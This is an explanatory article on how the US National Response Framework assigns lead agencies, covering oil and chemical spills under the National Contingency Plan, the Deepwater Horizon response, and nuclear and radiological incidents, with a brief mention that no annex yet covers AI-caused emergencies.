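# Lead agencies in the US National Response Framework and the missing annex for AI incidents

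## What is the National Response Framework, and what does a lead agency do?

The National Response Framework is the US federal government's general doctrine for responding to emergencies of every kind, from floods and wildfires to cyber intrusions and terrorist attacks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), issued the current fourth edition in October 2019. The Framework sets out what local, state, tribal and federal authorities, companies and charities do in an emergency and how they work together. It is not a step-by-step plan, and it gives no agency legal power.

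For many kinds of emergency, the federal government has chosen in advance a lead agency, which has primary responsibility for coordinating the federal response. For oil spills, for example, this is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Coast Guard. Congress and successive presidents made these assignments in statutes and directives. Federal agencies then work out the details in incident annexes, which are supplements each covering one hazard. There are annexes for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and power outages, but none for an emergency caused by an AI system. What an AI annex could achieve depends a good deal on what the existing annexes do, and on how much of a lead agency's power comes from sources other than annexes.

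### From local to federal response

Local fire, police and health services respond first to an American emergency. The state steps in when they run short, and federal agencies come last. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2018) describes this as a "bottom up" approach in which local, state and tribal governments stay in charge "except in the most extraordinary circumstances" and federal agencies supplement their work. States can also borrow people and equipment from one another under a mutual aid agreement, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. According to FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the plan federal agencies use to carry out the Framework, states should try this before asking for federal help, but they need not exhaust it first.

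Federal disaster aid usually comes under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act (Stafford Act). A governor or tribal chief executive declares that the state, territory or tribe cannot handle the situation without federal assistance, and requests particular types of aid for particular areas. FEMA evaluates the request and makes a recommendation. The President then decides whether to declare an emergency or a major disaster, and makes the initial decisions about which types of aid to authorise (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Either declaration counts as a Stafford Act declaration.

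The Framework adds a shared set of roles and structures to this sequence, so that a county emergency manager and a federal official who have never met can use the same terms and work within the same kind of organisation. It is always in effect. *Course Overview*, which opens FEMA's training course on it, explains that officials can use any part of the Framework at any time, including before a threat has turned into a disaster. FEMA adds that the Framework does not alter any agency's existing legal authority.

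### Functions, annexes and statutes

Emergency Support Functions, incident annexes and statutes are easy to confuse, because all of them attach the names of agencies to emergencies.

An Emergency Support Function is a standing group of agencies that supplies one type of help in any emergency. The fifteen functions include transportation (number 1), public health and medical services (number 8), and energy (number 12). A hurricane and an earthquake may well require most of the same ones. The 2008 *Emergency Support Function Annexes* describe them as "mechanisms for grouping functions" that federal agencies most often provide to states or to each other, with or without a Stafford Act declaration. Each has a coordinator, which manages the function during and between emergencies. One or more primary agencies under the coordinator have significant authority or resources for some part of the work,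 and support agencies provide the primary agencies with particular capabilities.

These labels matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework* (2011) noted that two of the functions left the needs of children in disasters to support agencies, among them Save the Children and Catholic Charities, and that no primary agency was responsible for children. Critics could fairly ask which organisation would lead on children's needs.

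An incident annex is organized around a hazard, such as a disease outbreak, and may draw on several Emergency Support Functions. DHS's *Incident Annexes* (2004) opens with a template that still gives a good idea of what an annex contains. Each annex explains the legal authorities specific to its hazard and the special declarations that may follow. It states the planning assumptions and what officials should do if those prove wrong, for example if they lose contact with senior decision-makers. It then describes the response from notification onwards and assigns responsibilities.

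The main role is coordinating agency, the older term for a lead agency. DHS defined coordinating agencies as those "providing the leadership, expertise, and authorities" for specific aspects of the response. A coordinating agency notifies the other agencies and gives them tasks, provides staff for operations, works with companies and plans for long-term support. The other agencies, called cooperating agencies, use their own authorities, experts and resources to conduct operations when DHS or the coordinating agency asks. In 2004 the annexes for cyber, nuclear and oil incidents each listed several coordinating agencies, which were to share or delegate the role depending on the nature or location of the incident.

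FEMA lists three possible sources of the power to take charge at the scene: statute, jurisdiction over the place, and delegation by a state or local government. By statute, the Coast Guard and EPA can command resources to stop a release of oil or hazardous substances. The Forest Service runs firefighting in national forests because it has jurisdiction there. During severe flooding in Colorado in 2013, local jurisdictions delegated search and rescue objectives to federal teams. Support functions and annexes do not supply this power, so an agency that an annex names as lead can only convene and advise unless it has authority from one of these three sources.

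### How the hazard annexes moved out of the Framework

Before September 11, 2001, the federal government had at least five emergency plans. The most general was FEMA's Federal Response Plan of April 1992, while others dealt with matters such as radiological emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress required a single plan in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and DHS issued the National Response Plan in December 2004. It had seven incident annexes: biological, catastrophic, cyber, food and agriculture, nuclear/radiological, oil and hazardous materials, and terrorism. DHS had not yet published the text of the food and agriculture annex, only its title.

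Officials first used the Plan in a catastrophe when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, and it worked badly. Users complained that the Plan, at more than 400 pages, did not make roles or the federal chain of command clear. The Stafford Act already required the President to appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer as soon as he declared a major disaster. DHS caused some of the confusion by adding a Principal Federal Official in the Plan, a post that no statute created, to represent the Secretary of Homeland Security. In Louisiana, William Lokey was the Federal Coordinating Officer and Michael Brown, the director of FEMA, was the Principal Federal Official. To observers, including DHS's inspector general, two people seemed to be in charge. Congress later barred DHS from spending money on Principal Federal Officials in Stafford Act emergencies and disasters.

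DHS replaced the Plan with the first National Response Framework, a document of roughly 80 pages that took effect in March 2008. The Framework still had seven incident annexes. DHS added one for mass evacuation and dropped the one for oil and hazardous materials, which the annex for Emergency Support Function 10 had superseded. The 2004 texts of the annexes for cyber incidents and terrorism were still in force in the summer of 2012.

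Most hazard annexes are no longer formally annexes to the National Response Framework, although people still often call them that. In 2011 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 8, on national preparedness. According to the trade publication Domestic Preparedness, the directive established a hierarchy with a national goal at the top, then frameworks, then Federal Interagency Operational Plans, with the incident annexes under those plans. FEMA's web page *Federal Interagency Operational Plans* listed a nuclear/radiological annex of October 2016 among the operational plans, and FEMA now presents its incident annexes as annexes to those plans. The Emergency Support Functions stayed with the Framework. FEMA (2019) released a new annex for function 14, on working with businesses and infrastructure owners, alongside the Framework's fourth edition.

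FEMA's 2023 operational plan lists five current incident annexes on the response and recovery side. It gives their hazards but not their lead agencies. The table shows the agencies that would normally lead, judging by their legal authorities and the Emergency Support Functions they coordinate. These leads are not quoted from the annexes.

| Incident annex | Usual federal lead |
| --- | --- |
| Biological | Department of Health and Human Services, for disease in people |
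| Food and Agriculture | Department of Agriculture, with Health and Human Services for much of the food supply |
| Power Outage | Department of Energy, for restoring energy supply |
| Nuclear/Radiological | Varies with the facility, the material and the cause |
| Oil/Chemical | EPA inland, the Coast Guard in coastal waters |

In any of these cases, FEMA coordinates the wider federal response if the President makes a Stafford Act declaration. A few other annexes exist, including FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025), which belongs to the same operational plans but covers a task rather than a hazard. Domestic Preparedness also mentions interagency planning for space weather. The 2023 list doesn't include terrorism or cyber incidents, though the government has a separate directive and plan for cyber incidents.

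### The Secretary of Homeland Security's general role

Above all the hazard-specific leads there is one official with a general role. President George W. Bush created it on February 28, 2003, in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5. The text, in Bush's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2003), makes the Secretary of Homeland Security "the principal Federal official for domestic incident management". The Secretary must coordinate the federal government's resources in a response if any one of four conditions applies:

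- a federal agency acting under its own authority has asked for the Secretary's help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal assistance;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the President has told the Secretary to take charge of managing the incident.

Read literally, the third condition gives the Secretary a coordinating duty in nearly every incident that needs a lead agency, because almost all of them will involve more than one agency. DHS took roughly that view in 2004, when it wrote that it "retains responsibility for overall domestic incident management" and that coordinating agencies support its mission.

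The 2023 operational plan divides the work differently. In Stafford Act incidents, the Secretary coordinates through the head of FEMA. In other incidents, various agencies may lead, and FEMA cites both the first directive and Presidential Policy Directive 44, which provides for the designation of lead agencies for specific types of incident. Where DHS is not the lead, the lead agency may ask DHS and FEMA for help. The two directives only partly define how the Secretary's general duty fits with another agency's lead in the same incident, and leave the rest to practice. A federal review of preparedness policy that began in 2025 could still change the arrangement.

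### With and without a Stafford Act declaration

A presidential declaration matters to a lead agency mostly because it lets FEMA pay for the response from the Disaster Relief Fund. The declaration also lets FEMA issue mission assignments, which are work orders directing another federal agency to complete a specific task. A Federal Coordinating Officer directs the federal side of the response from a Joint Field Office, a temporary headquarters shared with the state and other partners.

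Without a declaration, the Disaster Relief Fund and mission assignments are unavailable. The lead agency typically pays, though supporting agencies fund some of their own operations. If it needs another agency's people or equipment, it has to sign an agreement and usually reimburse that agency, often under the Economy Act, which lets federal agencies buy goods and services from each other. It can still call on the Emergency Support Functions on those terms, or use other structures that suit the incident better. FEMA warns that even an agency with full legal authority will be "severely limited" if it cannot get staff, services and materials, and it urges every potential lead to have contracts and agreements in place beforehand.

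Agencies can use incident annexes without a declaration. DHS's *Quick Reference Guide for the National Response Plan* (2006) explained that agencies could implement them under their own established authorities in incidents too small to count as nationally significant. When there is no declaration, the President may designate the lead agency, or the agencies involved may recognise one among themselves, according to a NOAA page that draws on the Framework. The second option is quick when the agencies agree, but it provides no way to choose a lead when two agencies both want the role or neither does.

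### Coordination without command

According to FEMA, the lead agency appoints a senior official to run the effort and decides which other agencies need to take part. It develops objectives and priorities, looks for gaps, and coordinates strategy with states and the private sector. It also gets information about the incident to the people who need it and acts as the principal public spokesperson.

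FEMA distinguishes this coordination from command, which takes place at the scene of the incident. There, a single Incident Commander may have overall responsibility, or several agencies with authority over the incident may form a Unified Command and direct the work jointly under one plan. Away from the scene, senior officials usually meet in a Unified Coordination Group. They agree on objectives and arrange the delivery of resources, but nobody in the group can direct action outside their own organisation's chain of authority. The lead agency cannot overrule an agency that disagrees with it, but it can try to persuade that agency, or the dispute can go up to the White House.

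The rules for criminal investigations are a strong example of this. In a complex incident, the Attorney General may appoint a senior law enforcement official to represent the investigation within the Unified Coordination Group. The Justice Department is also responsible for Emergency Support Function 13, which handles public safety and security, but the official may not direct that function's support without the group's approval. The Attorney General, acting through the FBI, continues to lead terrorism investigations regardless of who leads the wider response.

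Mission assignments are the closest thing in the system to an order from one agency to another. FEMA issues and funds them, and they require a Stafford Act declaration. In an incident without a declaration, the lead agency has no equivalent.

FEMA acknowledges that in novel, complex or large-scale incidents, federal agencies' authorities "may be overlapping, complicated, and/or uncertain", and that the President may then designate a single lead agency to coordinate strategy and execution. The other agencies keep exercising their own authorities in coordination with the lead agency, which does not command them.

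## Who leads when oil or chemicals are spilled?

The EPA leads the response to oil and chemical spills inland, and the Coast Guard leads on the coast. Both can do more than coordinate. Each sends an On-Scene Coordinator, a federal official who can legally give orders to the company that caused the spill. The coordinator can also draw on a standing fund without a Stafford Act declaration and take over the cleanup if the company does it badly.

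The rules are in EPA's *National Oil and Hazardous Substances Pollution Contingency Plan* (2024), which officials call the National Contingency Plan. It is a federal regulation (40 CFR Part 300), so it has legal force that incident annexes lack. The government wrote the first version in 1968, a year after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off the English coast.

Three statutes now form the legal basis for the plan. Section 311 of the Clean Water Act of 1972 covers oil and listed hazardous substances that reach water or shorelines. The Superfund law of 1980, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, covers hazardous substances released into water, soil or air, but not petroleum. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spilled 10.8 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. That act strengthened section 311 and made the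 owner or operator liable for the costs of a spill.

### Reporting a spill

Anyone in charge of a vessel or facility must notify the National Response Center as soon as they learn of a reportable spill. The center, a telephone desk at Coast Guard headquarters staffed around the clock, takes pollution reports for the whole country. Its staff immediately relay each report to the On-Scene Coordinator for the area and alert FEMA if the spill could become a major disaster. A company must report a chemical release even if some of the details are missing.

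A separate EPA regulation (40 CFR Part 110) covers oil and sets no minimum volume. A spill must be reported if it leaves a film or sheen on the water, discolours the surface or shoreline, deposits sludge beneath the surface, or breaks a water quality standard. Even a small amount of diesel can leave a sheen, which a ship's crew can check for by looking over the side.

EPA assigns each hazardous substance a reportable quantity of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds. The duty to report applies when at least that much escapes within 24 hours. The reportable quantity is 10 pounds for chlorine and 100 pounds for ammonia.

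The response can start before anything has spilled, because EPA defines a discharge of oil to include a substantial threat of one. A tanker that runs aground with its cargo intact can trigger a response.

### Choosing one coordinator

EPA and the Coast Guard choose On-Scene Coordinators in advance for every part of the country. In the coastal zone, they are generally the Captains of the Port, the Coast Guard officers responsible for particular port areas. The zone includes tidal waters, the Great Lakes and certain ports on inland rivers. The two agencies have agreed on its exact boundary and recorded it in regional plans.

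As an exception, the Defense and Energy departments provide the coordinators for hazardous substances released from their own sites and vessels. Some radiological releases come under other plans. For oil spilled in the coastal zone, the Coast Guard provides the coordinator even if another federal agency owns the ship.

A spill may have only one On-Scene Coordinator at a time. If oil threatens two areas, the agencies decide who will provide the coordinator based mainly on which area is in greater danger. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a Regional Response Team, one of thirteen standing groups of federal and state officials. If that team is also split, the National Response Team, a group of federal agencies, decides by vote if necessary. The general Framework has no comparable tie-break for incidents without a designated lead.

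Under the plan, the first official on the scene from any agency on the National Response Team can start the response before the coordinator arrives, in consultation with the coordinator. That official normally needs the coordinator's authorisation to spend money from the funds.

### Assessment, and cleanup by the company

The coordinator first makes a preliminary assessment of how serious the spill is, whether removal is feasible and who may be responsible. The coordinator then classifies an oil spill by size. A spill is minor below 1,000 gallons in inland waters or 10,000 gallons in coastal waters, major above 10,000 gallons inland or 100,000 gallons on the coast, and medium in between. A spill that threatens public health or causes significant public concern counts as major whatever its volume.

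The size of a spill mostly determines whom the coordinator tells. For a major spill, the coordinator must notify the Regional Response Team and the National Response Center at once, while for a minor one, monitoring the cleanup is enough. Control of the response depends more on whether the spill poses a "substantial threat to public health or welfare of the United States", a phrase that also covers fish, wildlife and beaches. EPA sets no number for this, so the federal duty to take charge depends on expert judgment, unlike the duty to report, which depends on a test that a deckhand can apply. The coordinator weighs the size and character of the spill and the nature of the threat, relying on experience of other spills and advice from senior officials.

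If there is no substantial threat of this kind, the coordinator may let the responsible party do the cleanup. The company must use the resources promised in its response plan, work effectively and follow the regulations. The coordinator must monitor the cleanup throughout. Where practicable, the company, the state and the coordinator work in a unified command, but the coordinator keeps final authority. If the work goes badly, the coordinator normally warns the company first. If the company still does not respond properly, the coordinator steps in and should notify the company that it may have to pay the government's costs. The coordinator can also add government equipment without finding that the company has failed.

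The government relies on companies partly because they have the equipment. FEMA's *Oil and Chemical Incident Annex* (2021) notes that the private sector owns and operates almost all the spill response equipment in the United States. Federal rules therefore require tank vessels and many oil facilities to have plans for a worst case discharge. For a ship, this means losing its entire cargo in bad weather. Coordinators periodically test these plans with unannounced drills.

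### When the federal official takes charge

The coordinator may direct or monitor everyone's work at any time, including the work of state agencies and private companies. If an oil spill poses a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the response, and should tell everyone involved as soon as practicable that the federal government is directing it. The coordinator can then ignore the usual federal rules on contracting and hiring, and can have a leaking ship destroyed.

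When the coordinator directs the work, the company's crews and contractors can carry on under federal orders, at the company's expense. The coordinator can instead bring in government teams or hire other contractors. The Coast Guard keeps three specialist Strike Teams for spills, on the Atlantic, Gulf and Pacific coasts, and EPA has an Environmental Response Team with expertise in chemistry, engineering and waste treatment.

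| Power | Main legal basis |
| --- | --- |
| Remove oil or listed hazardous substances from water, or direct others to do so | Clean Water Act, section 311, as amended in 1990 |
| Remove other hazardous substances from the environment | Superfund law, section 104 |
| Enter property to investigate or clean up a chemical release | Superfund law, section 104 |
| Order a company to act, or ask the Attorney General to go to court | Clean Water Act, section 311; Superfund law, section 106 |
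| Make the responsible party pay | Clean Water Act, section 311; Oil Pollution Act, section 1002; Superfund law, section 107 |

The government has more discretion with chemicals than with oil. Under the Superfund law, the lead agency may act when it finds a threat to health or the environment, after considering factors such as exposure of nearby people, contaminated drinking water and the risk of fire. It has no duty to act at any particular time. Removal work paid for by the Superfund normally stops after 12 months or $2 million in spending, though the agency can extend it in an emergency or where further work is otherwise appropriate. The stricter rule for oil also applies to some chemical spills, so the coordinator must take charge if a substance on the Clean Water Act list reaches water and poses a substantial threat to public health or welfare.

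### Who pays

Unlike most lead agencies, the coordinator at an oil spill can immediately draw on dedicated money from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund has historically been financed mainly by a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products. The Coast Guard runs the fund through its National Pollution Funds Center.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* explains that part of the fund is permanently appropriated, so officials can spend it on a response without waiting for Congress. The fund also pays eligible claims from people and businesses that suffered losses. The government then recovers the money from the responsible parties and returns it to the fund. Companies can also pay for the response directly, so the government doesn't have to advance the money.

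Liability under the Oil Pollution Act is strict, which means the government doesn't have to prove negligence. It is also joint and several, so the government can pursue any one responsible party for the full amount owed. For a ship, the responsible parties are the owner, the operator and anyone who has chartered it without a crew. For an offshore well, the responsible party is the company with the lease or permit for the area, regardless of who owns the drilling rig.

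A separate fund, the Superfund, pays for the federal response to releases of hazardous substances, and the government can recover those costs too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* (2013). Coordinators and their agencies must keep detailed records because they may have to justify the costs in court. For an oil spill, federal removal funding ends when the coordinator decides, after consulting the governors of the affected states, that the removal is complete.

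The government still uses the oil fund in this way. In a November 2025 filing, the White House budget office provided an additional advance for the cleanup after an August explosion at Smitty's Supply, a lubricants company in Louisiana (OMB, 2025). OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, a copy of a budget filing for the 2026 fiscal year, lists a $45 million advance for oil spill cleanup. The government can still bill Smitty's Supply or any other responsible party afterwards.

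### How the plan fits into the Framework

Agencies handle most spills under the National Contingency Plan alone. When they need wider help, Emergency Support Function 10 links that plan to the National Response Framework. EPA's *Emergency Support Function #10* (2008) lists EPA as the function's coordinator and both EPA and the Coast Guard as primary agencies. If an incident affects both the inland and coastal zones, EPA leads the function and the Coast Guard acts as its deputy.

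DHS may activate the function after a Stafford Act declaration, when another federal agency asks for help and pays for it, or when DHS decides it should lead the federal response to a spill. EPA and the Coast Guard can also ask DHS for other parts of the Framework while keeping the overall lead.

The On-Scene Coordinator keeps their authority when the function is activated. The teams and procedures in the National Contingency Plan usually stay in place too, although officials may simplify some of them after a Stafford Act declaration. The source of the money often changes, though. A coordinator might start work with the oil fund or the Superfund and continue with disaster relief money once the President has declared a disaster. The response therefore need not wait for a decision about who will finally pay.

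The *Oil and Chemical Incident Annex* of February 2021 replaced a version from June 2016. It sets out four levels of federal involvement:

1. The On-Scene Coordinator assesses the incident and decides that the company and the state or local authorities can handle it.
2. The coordinator uses the National Contingency Plan to bring in federal help.
3. The incident needs more help than the plan can supply, so one or more Emergency Support Functions join in. A Federal Resource Coordinator helps to organise the additional agencies.
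4. The President makes a Stafford Act declaration, and a Federal Coordinating Officer coordinates the wider response. EPA or the Coast Guard continues to lead the oil and chemical work.

The fourth level is rare. FEMA says very few chemical incidents have involved a Stafford Act declaration. A declaration is more likely when the spill is part of a larger disaster. In 2017, for example, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut off refrigeration at the Arkema chemical plant in Texas, and the chemicals stored there caught fire.

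Responsibility is less clearly divided for the largest spills. EPA and the Coast Guard decide whether to classify a discharge as a spill of national significance, one so complex that it needs extraordinary coordination between governments and the responsible party. DHS may then coordinate the federal response itself or leave the lead with EPA or the Coast Guard. Neither the 2008 function annex nor the National Contingency Plan gives criteria for that choice.

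In 2008, EPA or the Coast Guard was to lead the federal criminal investigation of a deliberate spill unless it was terrorism. FEMA now names the FBI as the lead for any law enforcement investigation, while EPA or the Coast Guard still runs the cleanup.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig that killed eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the seabed until July 15.

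The Deepwater Horizon spill was the largest oil spill ever in US waters. FEMA puts it at more than 200 million gallons, in line with government scientists' estimate that 4.9 million barrels left the well. In 2015 a federal judge in BP's penalty case found that about 3.2 million barrels, or 134 million gallons, entered the Gulf. That figure excludes the oil that BP captured before it reached the water.

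The lead agency was easy to choose because the well was in the coastal zone, where the Coast Guard leads and supplies the On-Scene Coordinator. BP was a responsible party because it held the lease, although Transocean owned the rig. On April 29, Secretary of Homeland Security Janet Napolitano announced the first designation of a spill of national significance. Within days she named Admiral Thad Allen, then head of the Coast Guard, as National Incident Commander.

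A National Incident Commander formally takes over only the On-Scene Coordinator's work of communicating with the public and coordinating resources nationally, while the coordinator continues to direct operations. In practice, Allen became the main public face of the response and was closely involved in its biggest decisions.

The Coast Guard had the legal authority to direct BP, but not the equipment or engineering knowledge to close a well a mile under water. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found in its report *Deep Water* (2011) that neither the industry nor the government had prepared for a blowout at that depth. In the first weeks, BP devised the attempts to stop the flow. Officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, reviewed BP's plans but lacked the expertise to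 challenge them effectively.

Oversight improved as the government brought in its own experts. Steven Chu, the Secretary of Energy, led a team that included scientists from the national laboratories. The team became more assertive after an attempt to plug the well with heavy drilling mud failed in late May. By July, government scientists were questioning BP's engineers in detail and helping to decide whether it was safe to keep the well shut. The commission recommended that federal agencies build up their own expertise in controlling wells before the next emergency.

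The case for relying on BP for equipment is quite strong. When reporters asked in May 2010 why the government did not push BP aside, Allen asked what it would replace BP with. BP had the engineers who knew the well, access to drilling rigs and underwater robots, and contracts with the firms that could build new equipment. A federal fleet able to do the same work would be expensive and would sit idle most of the time. Leaving the work to BP also meant that BP paid for much of it as it went along. Taking the work away could have let the company dispute who was to blame for later failures.

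This defence is much weaker for information. BP had a financial reason to keep estimates of the flow low, because Clean Water Act penalties rise with the number of barrels spilled. Early official estimates were 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists eventually put the flow at more than 50,000 barrels a day. The commission found that the low figures probably hampered planning to stop the flow, including the attempt to do so with drilling mud. In January 2013 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had told lawmakers about the flow rate. A government that cannot do the repair itself can still measure the damage independently, but federal officials did not do this well in the first weeks.

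State officials also contested the federal lead, although the Coast Guard's legal authority was clear. Governors and parish presidents on the Gulf coast were used to hurricanes, in which states ask for help and federal agencies support them. In this spill the Coast Guard was in charge, and the commission found that many local leaders did not know the National Contingency Plan or did not accept it. Elected officials wanted visible action, and Louisiana pressed for a chain of sand barriers offshore. Scientists and several agencies had doubts, but Allen eventually approved part of the scheme, and BP agreed to pay $360 million for it. The commission concluded that the barriers caught very little oil.

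The Coast Guard also needed more money for the spill than the funding rules allowed. It could draw $50 million a year from the emergency part of the oil fund, plus an advance of up to $100 million, so in June 2010 Congress let it take repeated advances for Deepwater Horizon. The Oil Pollution Act made BP liable for the full cleanup cost but capped its liability for economic and environmental damage at $75 million. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and under pressure from President Obama it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs.

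After the spill, the Interior Department began requiring companies that drill in deep water to show that they had access to equipment to cap and contain a blown-out well. Several large oil companies set up the Marine Well Containment Company to keep such equipment ready on the Gulf coast, and the capping equipment is still privately held.

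## Who leads in a nuclear or radiological incident?

The lead agency in a nuclear or radiological incident is usually the federal agency that owns, licenses or regulates the facility or material involved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that licenses civilian reactors, leads after an accident at a commercial power plant. The Department of Energy leads after an accident at its own laboratories. Location matters mainly for material that no federal agency owns or licenses, whereas in an oil spill it determines whether EPA or the Coast Guard leads.

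FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) contains the current assignments. It covers accidents and deliberate acts of every size, but not nuclear war. Most of these incidents are small, and typically involve a fairly weak radioactive source that somebody has lost, stolen or mishandled. But FEMA warns that even a relatively small nuclear detonation in a city could kill tens of thousands of people.

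FEMA states that the annex "does not create new authorities nor change existing ones". The lead agency's powers come from statutes such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Superfund law. Some of the presidential directives on terrorism that FEMA cites are secret, so the public annex does not contain all the rules.

### Matching the agency to the material

To lead, an agency must own, authorise, regulate or otherwise be responsible for the facility or activity that caused the incident, and must have authority to manage federal work at the site. FEMA applies this rule to particular cases in a table, summarised below.

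| Incident | Lead agency |
| --- | --- |
| Facility that the Defense or Energy department owns or operates | That department |
| Nuclear weapon or component in the custody of either department | That department |
| Radioactive material that either department owns or ships | That department |
| Facility or material with a licence from the NRC or an Agreement State | NRC |
| Facility with no federal owner and no licence, or whose owner cannot pay or respond | EPA |
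| Other radioactive material, including material in transport | Coast Guard in the coastal zone, EPA elsewhere |
| Spacecraft carrying radioactive material | NASA or the Defense Department for craft they manage; the Coast Guard or EPA for most others |
| Unwanted sealed sources with no disposal route | Department of Energy |
| Radioactive imports that officers intercept at or between ports of entry | Customs and Border Protection |
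| Contaminated imported goods that have already reached consumers | EPA |
| Unknown or unlicensed material | Coast Guard in the coastal zone if nobody imported it, otherwise EPA |
| Accidents with lost, found or abandoned sources | National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy |
| US help to a foreign government | State Department |
| Any deliberate act | DHS, through FEMA |

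Thirty-nine states, called Agreement States, license some radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. The NRC still leads the federal response to incidents involving those materials.

The main advantage of the rule is that the lead agency already tends to know the site and have legal power over it. The NRC has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and in extraordinary situations it can order an operator to take specific actions or transfer certain nuclear materials elsewhere. The Defense Department has an even stronger power. If a nuclear weapon in its custody ends up on private land, it can declare the surrounding area a National Defense Area, put up a barrier and take control. Officers seek the landowner's consent, but the boundary ultimately depends on military necessity. The Energy Department can set up a similar area around weapons in its own custody.

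The table leaves a few cases unclear. FEMA assigns unknown or unlicensed material found inland to EPA, and accidents with lost or found sources to the National Nuclear Security Administration, but a stray source in a scrapyard could easily fit both descriptions. FEMA also excludes commercial spacecraft licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration from those it assigns to the Coast Guard and EPA, and names no other lead for them. The general rule would suggest the aviation agency, although its authority is mostly over the hazards of launch and reentry.

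A nuclear or radiological incident can also have more than one lead agency, unlike an oil spill, which has only one On-Scene Coordinator at a time. If radiation from a commercial plant affects the surrounding area, FEMA may take over coordinating the federal response outside the plant while the NRC keeps the lead inside it. Agencies that share the lead are supposed to coordinate through national structures such as the Unified Coordination Group.

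### The operator's duties

The owner or operator must manage the emergency within the site, keep the radiation hazard as low as possible, notify the authorities and recommend measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. It may also be liable for response and recovery work beyond the site. State and local governments are responsible for protecting people in the surrounding area and typically decide whether to evacuate. Federal agencies advise these governments.

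The operator of a nuclear plant reports an emergency to state and local governments and to the NRC's operations center, which is staffed day and night. NRC engineers then make their own estimate of the damage and of what may happen next, and they check the operator's recommendations to the public. They can advise or direct the operator, which continues to run the plant.

Operators sort emergencies into four classes, which FEMA defines by conditions at the plant. The boundaries between the upper classes refer to EPA's Protective Action Guides, the radiation doses at which officials should consider steps such as evacuation or sheltering. The examples in the table are real events.

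| Class | Conditions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification of unusual event | A possible decline in plant safety, or a security threat. No release that needs a response outside the site is expected. | About a dozen plants declared one after an earthquake in Virginia in August 2011. |
| Alert | An actual or possible substantial decline in safety, or hostile action that endangers staff or equipment. Any release should be a small fraction of EPA's guide doses. | The North Anna plant, close to the epicentre of the same earthquake, lost its outside power supply. |
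| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public, or a damaging attack. Doses beyond the site boundary should stay below EPA's guides. | In March 1990 a truck cut off outside power to a reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the backup generator failed. |
| General emergency | Actual or imminent serious damage to the reactor core that could breach the containment, or attackers in control of the plant. Doses could exceed EPA's guides beyond the immediate site. | Three Mile Island in 1979, under an earlier version of the classes. |

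Operators of fuel plants and some other nuclear sites use only the two middle classes, with somewhat different definitions.

An operator can declare any of these classes before radiation escapes, which gives local officials time to act on a plan that is largely ready. Each plant has an emergency planning zone with a radius of about 10 miles, where the main danger is exposure to a passing radioactive cloud. A second zone, with a radius of about 50 miles, is for dealing with contaminated food and water. In a general emergency, officials would usually evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. They would tell most others in the 10-mile zone to go indoors and listen for instructions.

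### Four levels of federal response

FEMA uses four "coordination constructs", not the emergency class alone, to decide how much help the federal government sends. These are much the same as the four levels for oil and chemical incidents. An On-Scene Coordinator, usually from EPA or the Coast Guard, makes the first assessment by telephone or at the scene.

At the lowest level there is no federal response, because the operator and the state and local authorities can handle the incident. The coordinator only stays in contact with them.

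The second level is a unified command response, used when the coordinator has decided that the incident needs federal resources. The coordinator works with the lead agency, the state and the operator in a single command structure. Other agencies may send people and equipment.

An incident moves to the third level when it needs significantly more help than this arrangement can supply. The lead agency then asks DHS for support through the Emergency Support Functions. FEMA tells planners to assume that a nuclear incident will probably reach at least this level.

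The fourth level begins with a Stafford Act declaration, typically made because the incident has overwhelmed the state. The President can make the declaration without a governor's request if the incident is mainly a federal responsibility. After the declaration, the On-Scene Coordinator can still direct the operator's work.

FEMA sets no numerical thresholds for moving between levels. Officials consider how well the operator and the state are coping and which federal powers apply. They also consider deaths, injuries, people who need shelter, contamination, and damage to infrastructure and the economy. This approach is flexible, but reasonable officials could choose different levels for the same incident.

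The annex is less clear about who is in charge once several federal officials are present. FEMA makes the lead agency responsible for "leading and coordinating all aspects of the federal response", but writes in an appendix that the On-Scene Coordinator leads the federal response, or FEMA itself after a Stafford Act declaration. At an Energy Department laboratory, the department is the lead agency and provides the coordinator, but at a commercial reactor the NRC is the lead agency and the On-Scene Coordinator may well come from EPA.

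Funding can also be a problem. Without a declaration, agencies that provide extra help will seek reimbursement from the lead agency. The Superfund can pay for some radiological cleanups, but the NRC has no equivalent of the oil spill fund. At commercial plants, insurance under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, may cover some of the public's losses.

### Measuring the radiation

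Whichever agency leads the response, the Department of Energy initially runs the Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center, which combines radiation measurements from all the federal agencies. Most incidents are too small to need the center, but a state, the lead agency, FEMA or an On-Scene Coordinator can request it, and a Stafford Act declaration activates it automatically.

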